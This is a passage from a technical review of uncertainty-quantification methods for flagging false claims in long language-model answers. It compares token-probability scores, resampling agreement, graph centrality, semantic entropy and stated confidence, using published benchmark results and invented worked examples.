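The method also works better for some facts than for others. A person has only one year of birth, so any other year contradicts the one claimed. But winning an Emmy does not rule out winning an Oscar. A strict entailment model would label "She has won an Oscar" neutral towards "She has won an Emmy", and CCP would discard the Oscar alternative as a different type of claim. A false Emmy claim could then score close to 1, even if the language model had split its probability among five awards. Entailment models are often less strict, especially with short fragments, so the problem may be rarer in practice.

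### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the scores on biographies by seven models in four languages. The table gives the AUROC for each score. FActScore works only in English, so human annotators labelled the claims in the other languages, along with 100 English claims by Vicuna 13b.

| Model, language | Labels | CCP | Product | Perplexity | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
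| Mistral 7b, English | FActScore | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | FActScore | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13b, English | FActScore | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | FActScore | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | Human | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Yi 6b, Chinese | Human | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Jais 13b, Arabic | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
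| GPT-4, Arabic | Human | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Vikhr 7b, Russian | Human | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

CCP has the highest AUROC in every row, but most of the values are modest. An AUROC of 0.66 means that when a correct claim is paired with an incorrect one, the score ranks them in the wrong order about one time in three, compared with two in five at 0.60. All the scores also ranked claims less accurately later in the biographies.

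On the same 100 Vicuna claims, CCP scored 0.78 against human labels and 0.74 against FActScore's. Measured against the human labels, it also ranked claims better than FActScore did. Errors in FActScore's labels may therefore lower CCP's measured performance, although 100 claims is a small sample. The GPT-4 result is even weaker evidence. Only about 15 of its 200 claims were unsupported, so a difference of 0.01 between CCP and the product means very little.

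The precision-recall results show how hard it is to pick out false claims. On Mistral 7b, CCP had a PR-AUC of 0.34, not far above the chance level of 0.29, and the product scored 0.26. On Vicuna 13b, chance was 0.22, CCP scored 0.24 and the product 0.18. The margins of error, around 0.05, are wide enough to explain the product's below-chance scores, but the product clearly did not rank many false claims near the top. CCP did best relative to chance on Jais 13b, where it scored 0.33 against a chance level of 0.16.

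Low CCP scores flagged some real errors but also raised false alarms. "Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958" had a CCP of 0.18, and she died on 2 October. "Heisenberg was appointed as the director of the Max Planck Institute" had a CCP of about 0, although the annotators accepted it.

### Which steps make a difference

Fadeeva and colleagues varied parts of the method on Vicuna 13b's English biographies, where the standard version scores 0.66.

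The text given to the entailment model mattered most. AUROC fell to 0.64 when the model was given only the two words, and to 0.59, no better than the product, when it was given everything in the sentence up to the word. Two long fragments that differ only in their last word are almost identical, and the entailment model labelled too many of them as entailing. Using only the earlier words of the same claim avoids both problems, but it makes CCP depend on the matching of claims to words described in the previous section.

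Treating function words like any others lowered AUROC to 0.63. This fits the theory because words such as "on" and "in" often reflect the choice of what to say next, as in the example of Madonna's birth. The same change barely affected the product, which scored 0.59 with function words set to 1 and 0.60 without this adjustment.

Cutting the number of alternatives from ten to five lowered the score by 0.02, and using more than eight did not improve it. OpenAI's limit of five alternatives would therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.66 on Vicuna 13b. The product, which needs no alternatives, also scored lower on GPT-3.5-turbo than on the other English models. Something else about the model or its errors probably made its errors harder to detect.

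How the word scores were combined made little difference. Their product gave 0.66, their average and geometric mean both gave 0.65, and their minimum gave 0.64. These differences are within the margins of error, but the comparison is somewhat more reliable than those margins suggest because all the versions scored the same biographies.

### Results on newer models

CCP was still ahead in later tests, but by a smaller margin. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of claims in four European languages, covers two Llama 3 models, Gemma 3 and Ministral. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for a score based on the highest token probability at each step.

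*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 16 open models. They include fairly recent models, such as Gemma 3, and some older than Vicuna, such as Pythia and Bloom. The table gives the best AUROC for each score over the settings tried. KTC is the paper's own method.

| Score | Human labels (9,359 claims) | Automatic labels (19,884 claims) |
|---|---|---|
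| CCP | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| KTC | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Highest token probability | 0.67 | 0.73 |

With human labels, CCP's lead over entropy is only about 0.02, and even that may be an overestimate, since Dentan and colleagues tried 18 settings for CCP and three for entropy. The lead disappears among the most doubtful claims, which someone with little time would check first. When they flagged claims from the lowest score upwards until they had caught a fifth of the false ones, average precision was 0.69 for CCP, 0.70 for entropy and 0.78 for KTC. With automatic labels, CCP and KTC both reached 0.94 and entropy 0.89, but a few wrong labels can change this measure a lot.

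These results do not show that newer models make CCP work less well, because the questions, the languages and the way of splitting claims also differ from those in the original study. This version of CCP compares alternatives within a window of three to eight tokens on each side of the word, while the original compares them after the earlier words of the claim. The original ablation showed that CCP is sensitive to this choice. The entailment models were trained on English. Neither study includes a leading commercial model.

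Results conflict on whether the size of the entailment model matters. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it made no difference. For Dentan and colleagues, CCP fell to 0.57 or less with human labels when they used a model with 70 million parameters, well below the simple scores. The type of model may matter more than its size. The small model's name ends in "binary", which suggests that it gives two labels instead of three. If so, it could not distinguish contradicting alternatives from neutral ones, as CCP requires.

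KTC, short for kernel token contradiction, applies the idea behind CCP without the entailment model. It uses Wikipedia to find each token's most common neighbours, the tokens that appear directly before or after it. KTC treats two candidate tokens as contradictory if they share many neighbours, because one could then replace the other in a sentence. In "$1,699", for example, replacing "699" with "499" would state a different price. KTC puts these comparisons and the token probabilities into a matrix and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues. The entropy is high only when the model spreads its probability over several tokens that contradict each other.

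The Wikipedia rule works well for some kinds of words and badly for others. On a scale where 0 means full contradiction and 1 means none, pairs of months average 0.24, while pairs of animals average 0.83, almost the same as synonyms. KTC would therefore be better at detecting doubt about a month than about an animal.

### Adding attention weights

CCP treats each word separately. But after writing a word to which it assigned a low probability, the model may assign a high probability to the next word because it fits the previous one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) presents recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ), which carries uncertainty forward from one token to the next.

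As a model processes each token, components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets. Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that some heads usually give a lot of weight to the previous token, but much less when the model makes an error. When Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, it answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one such head gave sharply less weight to the previous token at "falcon".

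RAUQ picks, in each layer, the head that gives the most weight to the preceding token on average. The confidence in token *i* is then

*c*ᵢ = α*p*ᵢ + (1 − α)*a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ₋₁

where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability, *a*ᵢ is the weight on the preceding token, and *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the confidence in that token. Suppose α is 0.2, the token has a probability of 0.9, and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.56. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.24, although the token's probability has not changed. RAUQ averages the logarithms of these values over the answer and uses the least confident of the middle layers.

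Across question answering, summarization and translation by four models, RAUQ had an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the product and 0.29 for CCP. These tests scored whole answers, so they do not show how well RAUQ would rank claims within an answer. The four models had not been trained to follow instructions. For models that had, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9, which gives the attention term little weight, and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on entropy.

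They describe attention weights as readily available for any model whose internals are open. Dentan and colleagues disagree, and left an older attention-based method out of their comparison because fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not output the weights.

### Limited access, hidden reasoning and confident errors

Restricted access to probabilities affects CCP more than the product, because the product needs only the probability of each token written, while CCP also needs the probabilities of alternative tokens. If nobody saved the probabilities for a text, both methods require running the model over it again.

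Bakman and colleagues tested a way to score claims without using the original answer's token probabilities. A language model turns each claim into a question, such as "How many Grammy Awards has Madonna won?", and the model under test answers it. The confidence score is based on the new answer's token probabilities if that answer agrees with the claim, and is set to the lowest possible value if it disagrees. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always worked better than using one. This method avoids matching claims to words in the original answer. However, the service must still return probabilities for the new answers, and the scores did worse than on ordinary short questions.

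Instructions can also distort the probabilities. When Bakman and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, probability-based scores became worse at ranking short answers, especially on GPT-4o-mini. A company that puts a similar instruction in its system prompt could weaken its error detection without noticing.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. If the reasoning arrives at 20 Grammys, the model can more or less copy the number into its answer, with a probability close to 1. Any uncertainty about the number would then appear only in the token probabilities of the reasoning.

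Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using the probability of the answer's letter as the confidence score. The gpt-oss and Magistral models tended to settle on an option early in their reasoning and then put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 explored several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it. The effect on claim scores remains uncertain, because a single letter is much simpler than a claim in a biography.

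The same study found extreme letter probabilities in many instruction-tuned models that do not reason before answering, and it concludes that such scores are no longer useful as signals of error. That conclusion may not hold for ranking, which the study did not use as a criterion, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 can still put two claims in the right order. CCP ranked claims from Vicuna 13b, a model of this type, better than chance.

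Müller and colleagues also applied CCP to whole answers and found the scores useless, mostly because of length. If every word in an answer scores 0.99, the product over 1,000 words is about 0.00004. The product over the eight words of a typical claim is 0.92, so this problem mostly disappears when CCP scores claims separately.

Confident errors are harder to catch. If a model learned the wrong number of Grammys from many texts, it may give "20" a probability of 0.99, and every score in this section will be high. Fadeeva and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that Stephen Hawking showed an early aptitude for science, yet its CCP was about 0.8. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers they examined that had high confidence under RAUQ repeated common misconceptions. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a set written to provoke such misconceptions, so the proportion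 is probably lower in ordinary use. A better way of sorting the alternatives would not catch confident errors, because the model gives the correct answer almost no probability.

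## Confidence from agreement across resampled answers

Black-box methods based on resampling measure how often each claim from the original answer appears in new answers to the same prompt. If ten sampled biographies of Madonna agreed on her birthplace but not on how many Grammys she has won, the birthplace would get a high score and the number of Grammys a low one.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) sets out the assumption behind comparing resampled answers. If a model has learned about a subject, its sampled answers probably contain the same facts. If it has not, they probably contain invented details that differ and contradict one another. For example, a model whose training text often mentions Lionel Messi will give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it will spread the probability over many professions, so each sample may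 name a different one.

Resampling can also detect uncertainty that token probabilities miss because the model has already chosen a number in its hidden reasoning. Each new sample repeats the reasoning from the start, so if the reasoning sometimes produces 20 Grammys and sometimes seven, the answers will differ too. Two of the five models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, reason before they answer, and agreement worked about as well for them as for the others.

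Users can run into this variation without looking for it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases the answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent. Some of this inconsistency may come from updates to the chatbots rather than random sampling.

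### When agreement and truth come apart

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Resampling can detect such errors, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time, or a systematic failure of reasoning.

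Full Fact found mistakes that a chatbot could easily repeat across answers. Several chatbots gave rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot leaves out that caveat in every answer, its samples will agree perfectly despite the mistake.

The assumption also fails for true claims that samples often omit. A biography has room for perhaps thirty claims, and each sample selects different ones. A true detail may therefore appear in only one sample out of ten, even if the model would give it correctly whenever asked. For example, a shorter biography of Madonna could easily leave out her philanthropic work.

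Agreement therefore measures how often the model makes a claim, which depends partly on how likely it is to mention the subject. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat claims that some samples omit.

### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The simplest method compares the claim *c* with each of *m* sampled answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, and averages the results:

confidence(*c*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *s*(*y*ⱼ, *c*)

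Here *s* measures how well one sampled answer supports the claim. It can be a yes or no from a language model, in which case the confidence is the share of samples that imply the claim. It can also be one of three scores from an entailment model: the entailment probability, the probability of no contradiction (non-contradiction), or the entailment probability with the neutral class left out (contrasted entailment).

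Manakul and colleagues applied the idea to sentences, comparing each with 20 samples. They tried five methods, all of which give higher scores to more uncertain sentences. In one, a language model judges whether a sample supports the sentence, with "Yes" counted as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Another uses the contradiction probability from an entailment model, leaving out the neutral class. A third trains a very simple language model on the samples and scores the sentence by how improbable it is under that model. This replaces the token probabilities that a commercial service may hide.

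The test used 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, of which annotators judged only 27% fully accurate. Using GPT-3's own token probabilities to detect the inaccurate sentences gave a PR-AUC of 0.83, against a chance level of 0.73, and comparing samples did considerably better. This was probably an easier task than finding two mistakes in an otherwise accurate biography, because most of the sentences contained errors and GPT-3 had invented some passages entirely.

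Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, score a sentence by the probability that a sample entails it, computed without the neutral class and averaged over the samples. Their variant Luq-Atomic does the same for atomic claims. They chose entailment over contradiction because a sample can avoid contradicting a sentence by being about something else. But without the neutral class, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, so Luq's score for a sentence is 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's entailment-model score. The methods differ for whole answers, where Luq treats each sample in turn as the answer to be checked and averages the results.

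For biographies by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Luq's confidence correlated at 0.85 with the share of supported claims. For GPT-4 the correlation was 0.60, perhaps because most of its answers were fairly accurate and it declined 13% of the questions. Luq-Atomic did better than the sentence-level version. These correlations are for whole answers, so they do not show how well the scores rank claims within an answer.

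### Five samples of the Madonna biography

Suppose a model writes five more biographies of Madonna. The table shows what each one contains on five points, with a dash where it omits the point. The samples and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Sample | Birthplace | Grammys | Golden Globe | Emmy | Philanthropic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bay City | seven | yes | – | yes |
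| 2 | Bay City | 20 | yes | – | – |
| 3 | Bay City | seven | – | – | – |
| 4 | Bay City | five | – | yes | – |
| 5 | Bay City | – | yes | – | – |

An entailment model compares each sample with each claim from the original answer. Assume that it gives the following probabilities, depending on whether the sample agrees with the claim, contradicts it or leaves it out:

| Sample | P(entail) | P(neutral) | P(contradict) | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
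|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Contradicts | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Leaves it out | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

For the claim that Madonna has won 20 Grammys, one sample agrees, three contradict it and one leaves it out. The entailment score is (0.90 + 3 × 0.02 + 0.03)/5, or 0.20. The same calculation for the other claims and scores gives:

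| Claim in the original answer | True? | Entailment | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| She has won 20 Grammy Awards. | No | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| She has won a Golden Globe Award. | Yes | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| She has won an Emmy Award. | No | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| She does philanthropic work. | Yes | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

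Entailment scores an omission almost as low as a contradiction. The Emmy claim and the true claim about philanthropic work therefore get the same low score, although no sample contradicts either. With non-contradiction, an omission counts almost as agreement, so the Emmy claim scores about as high as the birthplace, which all five samples confirm. None of the three scores can distinguish the Emmy claim from the one about philanthropic work, because each claim appears in one sample and the other four omit it.

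Contrasted entailment handles omissions unpredictably. When a sample does not mention the subject, both remaining probabilities are tiny, so the score computed from them is mostly noise. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.03 give a score of 0.50, but 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.75, and 0.01 and 0.03 give 0.25.

In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, plain entailment ranked claims best of the three on every combination of model and question set. Its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of non-contradiction and up to 0.04 higher than that of contrasted entailment. So an omission is, on average, evidence against a claim. This makes sense if most biographies repeat the main facts about a person, while a model that invents a detail seldom invents the same one twice. But plain entailment also gives low scores to true but minor details.

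### Matching a claim to its closest counterpart

Entailment models work less well on long texts, and a whole biography is much longer than one claim. A second method therefore splits the samples as well, and compares the claim only with the sentence or claim *u* in each sample that fits it best:

confidence(*c*) = (1/*m*) × Σ max *s*(*u*, *c*), where the maximum is over all units *u* in sample *y*ⱼ

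Zhang and colleagues call their sentence version Luq-Pair. Because both texts are now about the same length, *s* can also measure similarity. One of SelfCheckGPT's five scores does this with BERTScore, which compares two sentences word by word using the words' hidden states. Similarity can miss factual disagreements, since "She has won seven Grammy Awards" and "She has won 20 Grammy Awards" are nearly identical sentences.

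Taking the maximum also makes the non-contradiction score uninformative. Almost any biography of Madonna contains a sentence unrelated to Grammys, which therefore doesn't contradict the claim about them. That sentence scores close to 1 and becomes the best match, even if the next sentence gives a different number of Grammys. This probably explains why matched non-contradiction did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.48 to 0.50) on the science and geography questions that Bouchard and colleagues used.

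The evidence on whether matching helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that Luq-Pair tracked the accuracy of whole answers better than Luq did. Bouchard and colleagues tried matching only on sentences, because matching claims required too much computation. On biographies, their best matched score did worse than their best unmatched score for all five models. On the other questions, the two were about equal.

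### Claims and answers as a graph

The methods so far score each claim separately. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also use the connections between claims:

1. Sample several answers and split them all into claims.
2. Merge the lists, so that each distinct claim appears once.
3. Build a graph with a node for every answer and every claim, and draw a line between an answer and a claim if the answer implies the claim.
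4. Score each claim by its centrality, a measure of how well connected its node is.

The simplest centrality is degree, the number of lines that meet at a node. Dividing it by the number of answers gives the share of answers that imply the claim, so counting agreement is a special case of this method. Closeness also depends on how many steps it takes to reach every other node along the lines. With *m* answers and *q* distinct claims, Bouchard and colleagues compute it as

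closeness(*c*) = (*m* + 2(*q* − 1)) / (sum of the distances from *c* to all other nodes)

The numerator is the smallest possible sum of distances. A claim has this sum if every answer contains the claim, because each answer is then one step away and every other claim is two steps away.

The five Madonna samples contain seven distinct claims, counting each of the three Grammy totals separately, so the numerator is 5 + 12 = 17. The claim about philanthropic work is one step from Sample 1 and three from each of the other samples. It is two steps from each of the three other claims in Sample 1 and four from each of the remaining three. These distances add up to 31, so its closeness is 17/31, or 0.55. The Emmy claim shares Sample 4 with only two other claims, so its distances add up to 33 and its closeness is 0.52. The claim of 20 Grammys also has a closeness of 0.52, while the Golden Globe claim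 has 0.68 and the birthplace claim has 1.

A simple count gives the philanthropic work, the Emmy and the 20 Grammys the same score of 0.2. Closeness scores the philanthropic work, which is the true claim, slightly higher because its sample has more in common with the others. If the Emmy had been in Sample 1 and the philanthropic work in Sample 4, closeness would have favoured the false claim. The method therefore relies on errors occurring mostly in unusual answers. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-3.5's biographies, where false claims were on average farther from other claims than true ones were.

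Closeness had a higher AUROC than a plain count in all twelve comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.06. The comparisons covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on two question sets, with either five or ten samples. For biographies with ten samples from GPT-3.5, for example, closeness reached 0.90 and the count reached 0.85.

Part of that advantage probably comes from breaking ties. A count over five answers has at most six possible values, so many claims get the same score. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count also breaks ties, and raised the AUROC in most settings. Closeness had a smaller lead over the count with ten samples than with five for every model and question set, as expected if ties were part of the reason. An entailment probability has few ties, which may be why closeness improved on it so little in the later tests by Bouchard and colleagues.

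Two other centralities, betweenness and PageRank, have weaknesses that follow from their definitions. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a claim. No such path runs through a claim that only one answer contains, so all of these claims score 0, whether true or false. PageRank is the share of time that a random walk along the lines spends at each node. These shares add up to 1, so the average score in a graph with a hundred nodes is 0.01. If we treat such scores as probabilities, they imply that almost every claim is false, which is why PageRank's calibration error is more than 0.6.

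### Turning claims into questions

To avoid the problem of omitted claims, Farquhar and colleagues ask the model about each claim directly, so that every new answer addresses the same point. They found that regenerating each sentence of a biography from the text before it often produced sentences about something else, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. Differences between those samples reflect variation in topic rather than uncertainty about the facts.

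The score is semantic entropy, which they first defined for short answers. An entailment model or a language model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If *P*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, the semantic entropy is

−Σ *P*ₖ log *P*ₖ

This version is for models that return only text. When token probabilities are available, they can be used to estimate the probability of each cluster. Across 30 combinations of model and task with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

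For a long answer, a language model first splits the text into factual claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim could answer. The original model then gives three new answers to each question. The method computes the semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, then averages the entropy over each claim's questions.

For the Grammy claim, the question might be "How many Grammy Awards has Madonna won?" If the new answers are 7, 7 and 5, then together with the original answer of 20 they form three clusters, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.04, compared with a maximum of 1.39 if all four answers differed. Dividing the entropy by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.25.

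Entropy measures how much the answers vary, regardless of which cluster contains the claim. If the original claim is 20 and the three new answers are 20, 20 and 7, the clusters have shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.56. If all three new answers are 7, the shares are 1/4 and 3/4, so the entropy is the same even though every new answer contradicts the claim.

The clustering can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others, the program put them in different clusters and reported uncertainty, although the answers did not conflict.

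Farquhar and colleagues tested the long version on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. This version ranked the claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. They labelled the claims by hand, which avoids mistakes by an automatic judge, but the test was small.

### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same answers, with ten samples per prompt. For the question method, they wrote one question per claim and compared one answer to that question with five others. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind on biographies ("Bio") and on questions about science and geography ("Sci").

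| Model | Whole answers, Bio | Graph, Bio | Questions, Bio | Whole answers, Sci | Graph, Sci | Questions, Sci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
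| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

Plain entailment was always the best whole-answer score. It had the highest AUROC in two of the ten settings and was less than 0.01 behind the best graph score in the other eight. It also had the highest PR-AUC, computed with true claims as the target, in all ten.

The comparison even favours the graph method slightly, because the table shows the best of five centralities in each column. Closeness was usually the best on biographies but fell about 0.01 behind entailment on the other questions, where PageRank did better. Someone choosing a score in advance would not know which centrality to pick. The graph method also has to split and merge every sample, so there is little reason to prefer it when entailment probabilities are available. It remains useful with yes-or-no judgements from a language model, where Jiang and colleagues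 found larger gains.

All the scores did worse on the science and geography questions, and Bouchard and colleagues do not explain why. These prompts asked for some facts about a subject, which leaves more choice about what to mention than a biography does, so a claim's omission from a resampled answer may have been less informative.

### Why questions work poorly for small claims

The question method scored 0.08 to 0.16 below the best score in each setting. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this gap to the size of the claims, and give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If the model answers "comedian" and then "writer", the low agreement does not indicate an error. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan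 an actor?" has only one, but the question gives it away.

The sentence the claim came from listed all five professions. "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" is a good question for that sentence, because the full list is the only complete answer. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger units, which they call factoids, that often contained several atomic claims. Bouchard and colleagues think this explains why the earlier study got better results. It may be only part of the explanation, since the two studies also used different models, people and labels.

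By the same reasoning, the method should work better for facts with a single value, such as when Madonna was born, than for facts with many, such as which awards she has won. Claims also need enough context for a question to make sense, because a question about "him" or "the album" would be useless. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand and found 13 that could not be understood alone.

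Their version has another weakness, which comes from the formula. It compares the new answers only with one another:

confidence(*c*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *s*(*a*₀, *a*ⱼ)

Here *a*₀ to *a*ₘ are all new answers to the question. If the model answers "seven" every time, the false claim of 20 Grammys gets a confidence close to 1, because the answers are compared with each other and not with the claim. The study did not measure how often this happens, but comparing each new answer with the claim would avoid it.

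### How many samples are enough

Bouchard and colleagues found that when claims were compared with whole answers, increasing the number of samples from one to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07. Going beyond five samples usually added less than 0.01. They did not run this test for the graph or question methods.

Each extra sample improves the estimate by less than the one before, mostly for statistical reasons. If a model makes a claim in half of its answers, the share observed in *m* samples has a standard error of √(0.25/*m*), which is 0.50 for one sample, 0.29 for three, 0.22 for five and 0.16 for ten. More samples also don't fix errors that would remain even if the share were known exactly. If the model repeats a misconception in every answer, agreement will be complete with either five samples or a thousand.

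Extra samples help yes-or-no counts somewhat more than they help entailment probabilities. In Jiang and colleagues' results, going from five samples to ten raised the AUROC of the plain count by 0.02 to 0.03, probably because the count can take more distinct values with ten. Five samples are a reasonable default for entailment probabilities, but ten may be worth using for counts.

### Samples that share a false premise

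Errors can recur across samples even when the model is unsure. Fan, Duan and Xu (*IUQ*, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing car designer. Three of the five described him as an Irish architect. One of these also credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The claim that he is an Irish architect still got an agreement score of 0.60.

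When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The model rarely contradicts itself within a biography because each sentence has to fit the ones before it. A separate question removes that constraint and can reveal the model's uncertainty.

IUQ, short for interrogative uncertainty quantification, combines such questions with agreement across samples:

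1. Compute the agreement *S*, the share of five samples that imply the claim.
2. Have the model write up to three questions about the claim and answer each one three times in a separate session.
3. Have the model estimate what fraction of those answers contradicts the claim or the claims before it. One minus the average of this fraction is the faithfulness *F*.
4. Add up the unfaithfulness of the claim and the claims before it, giving less weight to distant ones: *W*ᵢ = Σ (1 − *F*ⱼ) × exp(−λ(*i* − *j*)), where *j* runs from the first claim to claim *i*.
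5. Use *W* to reduce the confidence that *S* alone would give.

For the architect claim, the model rated the contradiction at 0.5, 1 and 1 for the three answers, so *F* is 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. Because this is the first claim, its *W* is 1 − *F*, or 0.83. The second claim, about green building, has an *F* of 0.40. If λ is set so that the weight halves with each step, its *W* is 0.60 + 0.83/2, or about 1.0. The false claim about the person's profession therefore lowers confidence in the next claim too.

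The published formula for step 5 defines uncertainty as *S* multiplied by *W*. This cannot be right as printed, because it would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports. The discussion of the Byrne example makes the intended direction of the score clear, but not the exact calculation behind the results.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and on 50 prompts about other topics from the LongFact set. The table gives the average AUROC.

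| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples (*S*) | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

IUQ improved on plain agreement for every model, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. Closeness was slightly better than agreement on biographies and slightly worse on LongFact, which fits the near tie Bouchard and colleagues found. The entropy of the separate answers was again much weaker on its own, so questions seem to work better as a supplement to agreement than as a replacement.

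Most of IUQ's gain over agreement alone comes from the contradiction check. On four of the models, agreement alone averaged 0.825 on biographies. Adding the check raised the average to 0.849, and also passing doubt on to later claims raised it only to 0.856. In another test, Fan and colleagues compared the answers with the claims after the one in question instead of those before it. The average on biographies fell from 0.864 to 0.846, still above agreement alone. So nearly half of the gain does not depend on checking a claim against the text before it.

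Checking for contradiction also suits small claims better than checking whether answers match. "Comedian" does not contradict the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, so a different correct answer need not lower the score. But false claims can also score well for the same reason. The invented biography gave Byrne a "President's Award of Excellence in Architecture", and when Fan and colleagues asked about his awards, the model named two other architecture medals. These did not clearly contradict the claim, so its faithfulness was 0.72. Only one of the five samples mentioned the award, so the claim did score poorly on agreement. If the model had called Byrne an architect in every biography and in every separate answer, neither part of IUQ would have cast doubt on that claim.

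## Confidence the model states about its own claims

Resampling estimates confidence indirectly, by counting how often a model repeats a claim. A more direct method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model can judge each claim after finishing the answer, or include a number or a hedge such as "I am not sure" as it writes. This method does not require comparing sampled answers, but without special training, the model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which claims in a long answer are false.

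### Four ways of asking

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. It measures confidence as the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a claim is true. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had models state their confidence as a number instead. Newer methods have the model express its confidence while it writes the answer. The prompts and outputs below are invented.

| Method | What the model sees when it judges | Sample prompt | Sample output |
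|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The claim, usually with the finished biography | Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards. Is this true or false? | "False", with a probability of 0.35 for "True" |
| Number requested afterwards | The same | From 0 to 10, how confident are you that Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards? | 7 |
| Number in the answer | The request, the text so far and the sentence it has just written | Write a biography of Madonna. After each sentence, give your confidence from 0 to 10. | She has won 20 Grammy Awards. (4) |
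| Hedging words | The request and the text so far | Write a biography of Madonna. Express uncertainty about anything you are unsure of. | I am not sure how many Grammy Awards she has won. |

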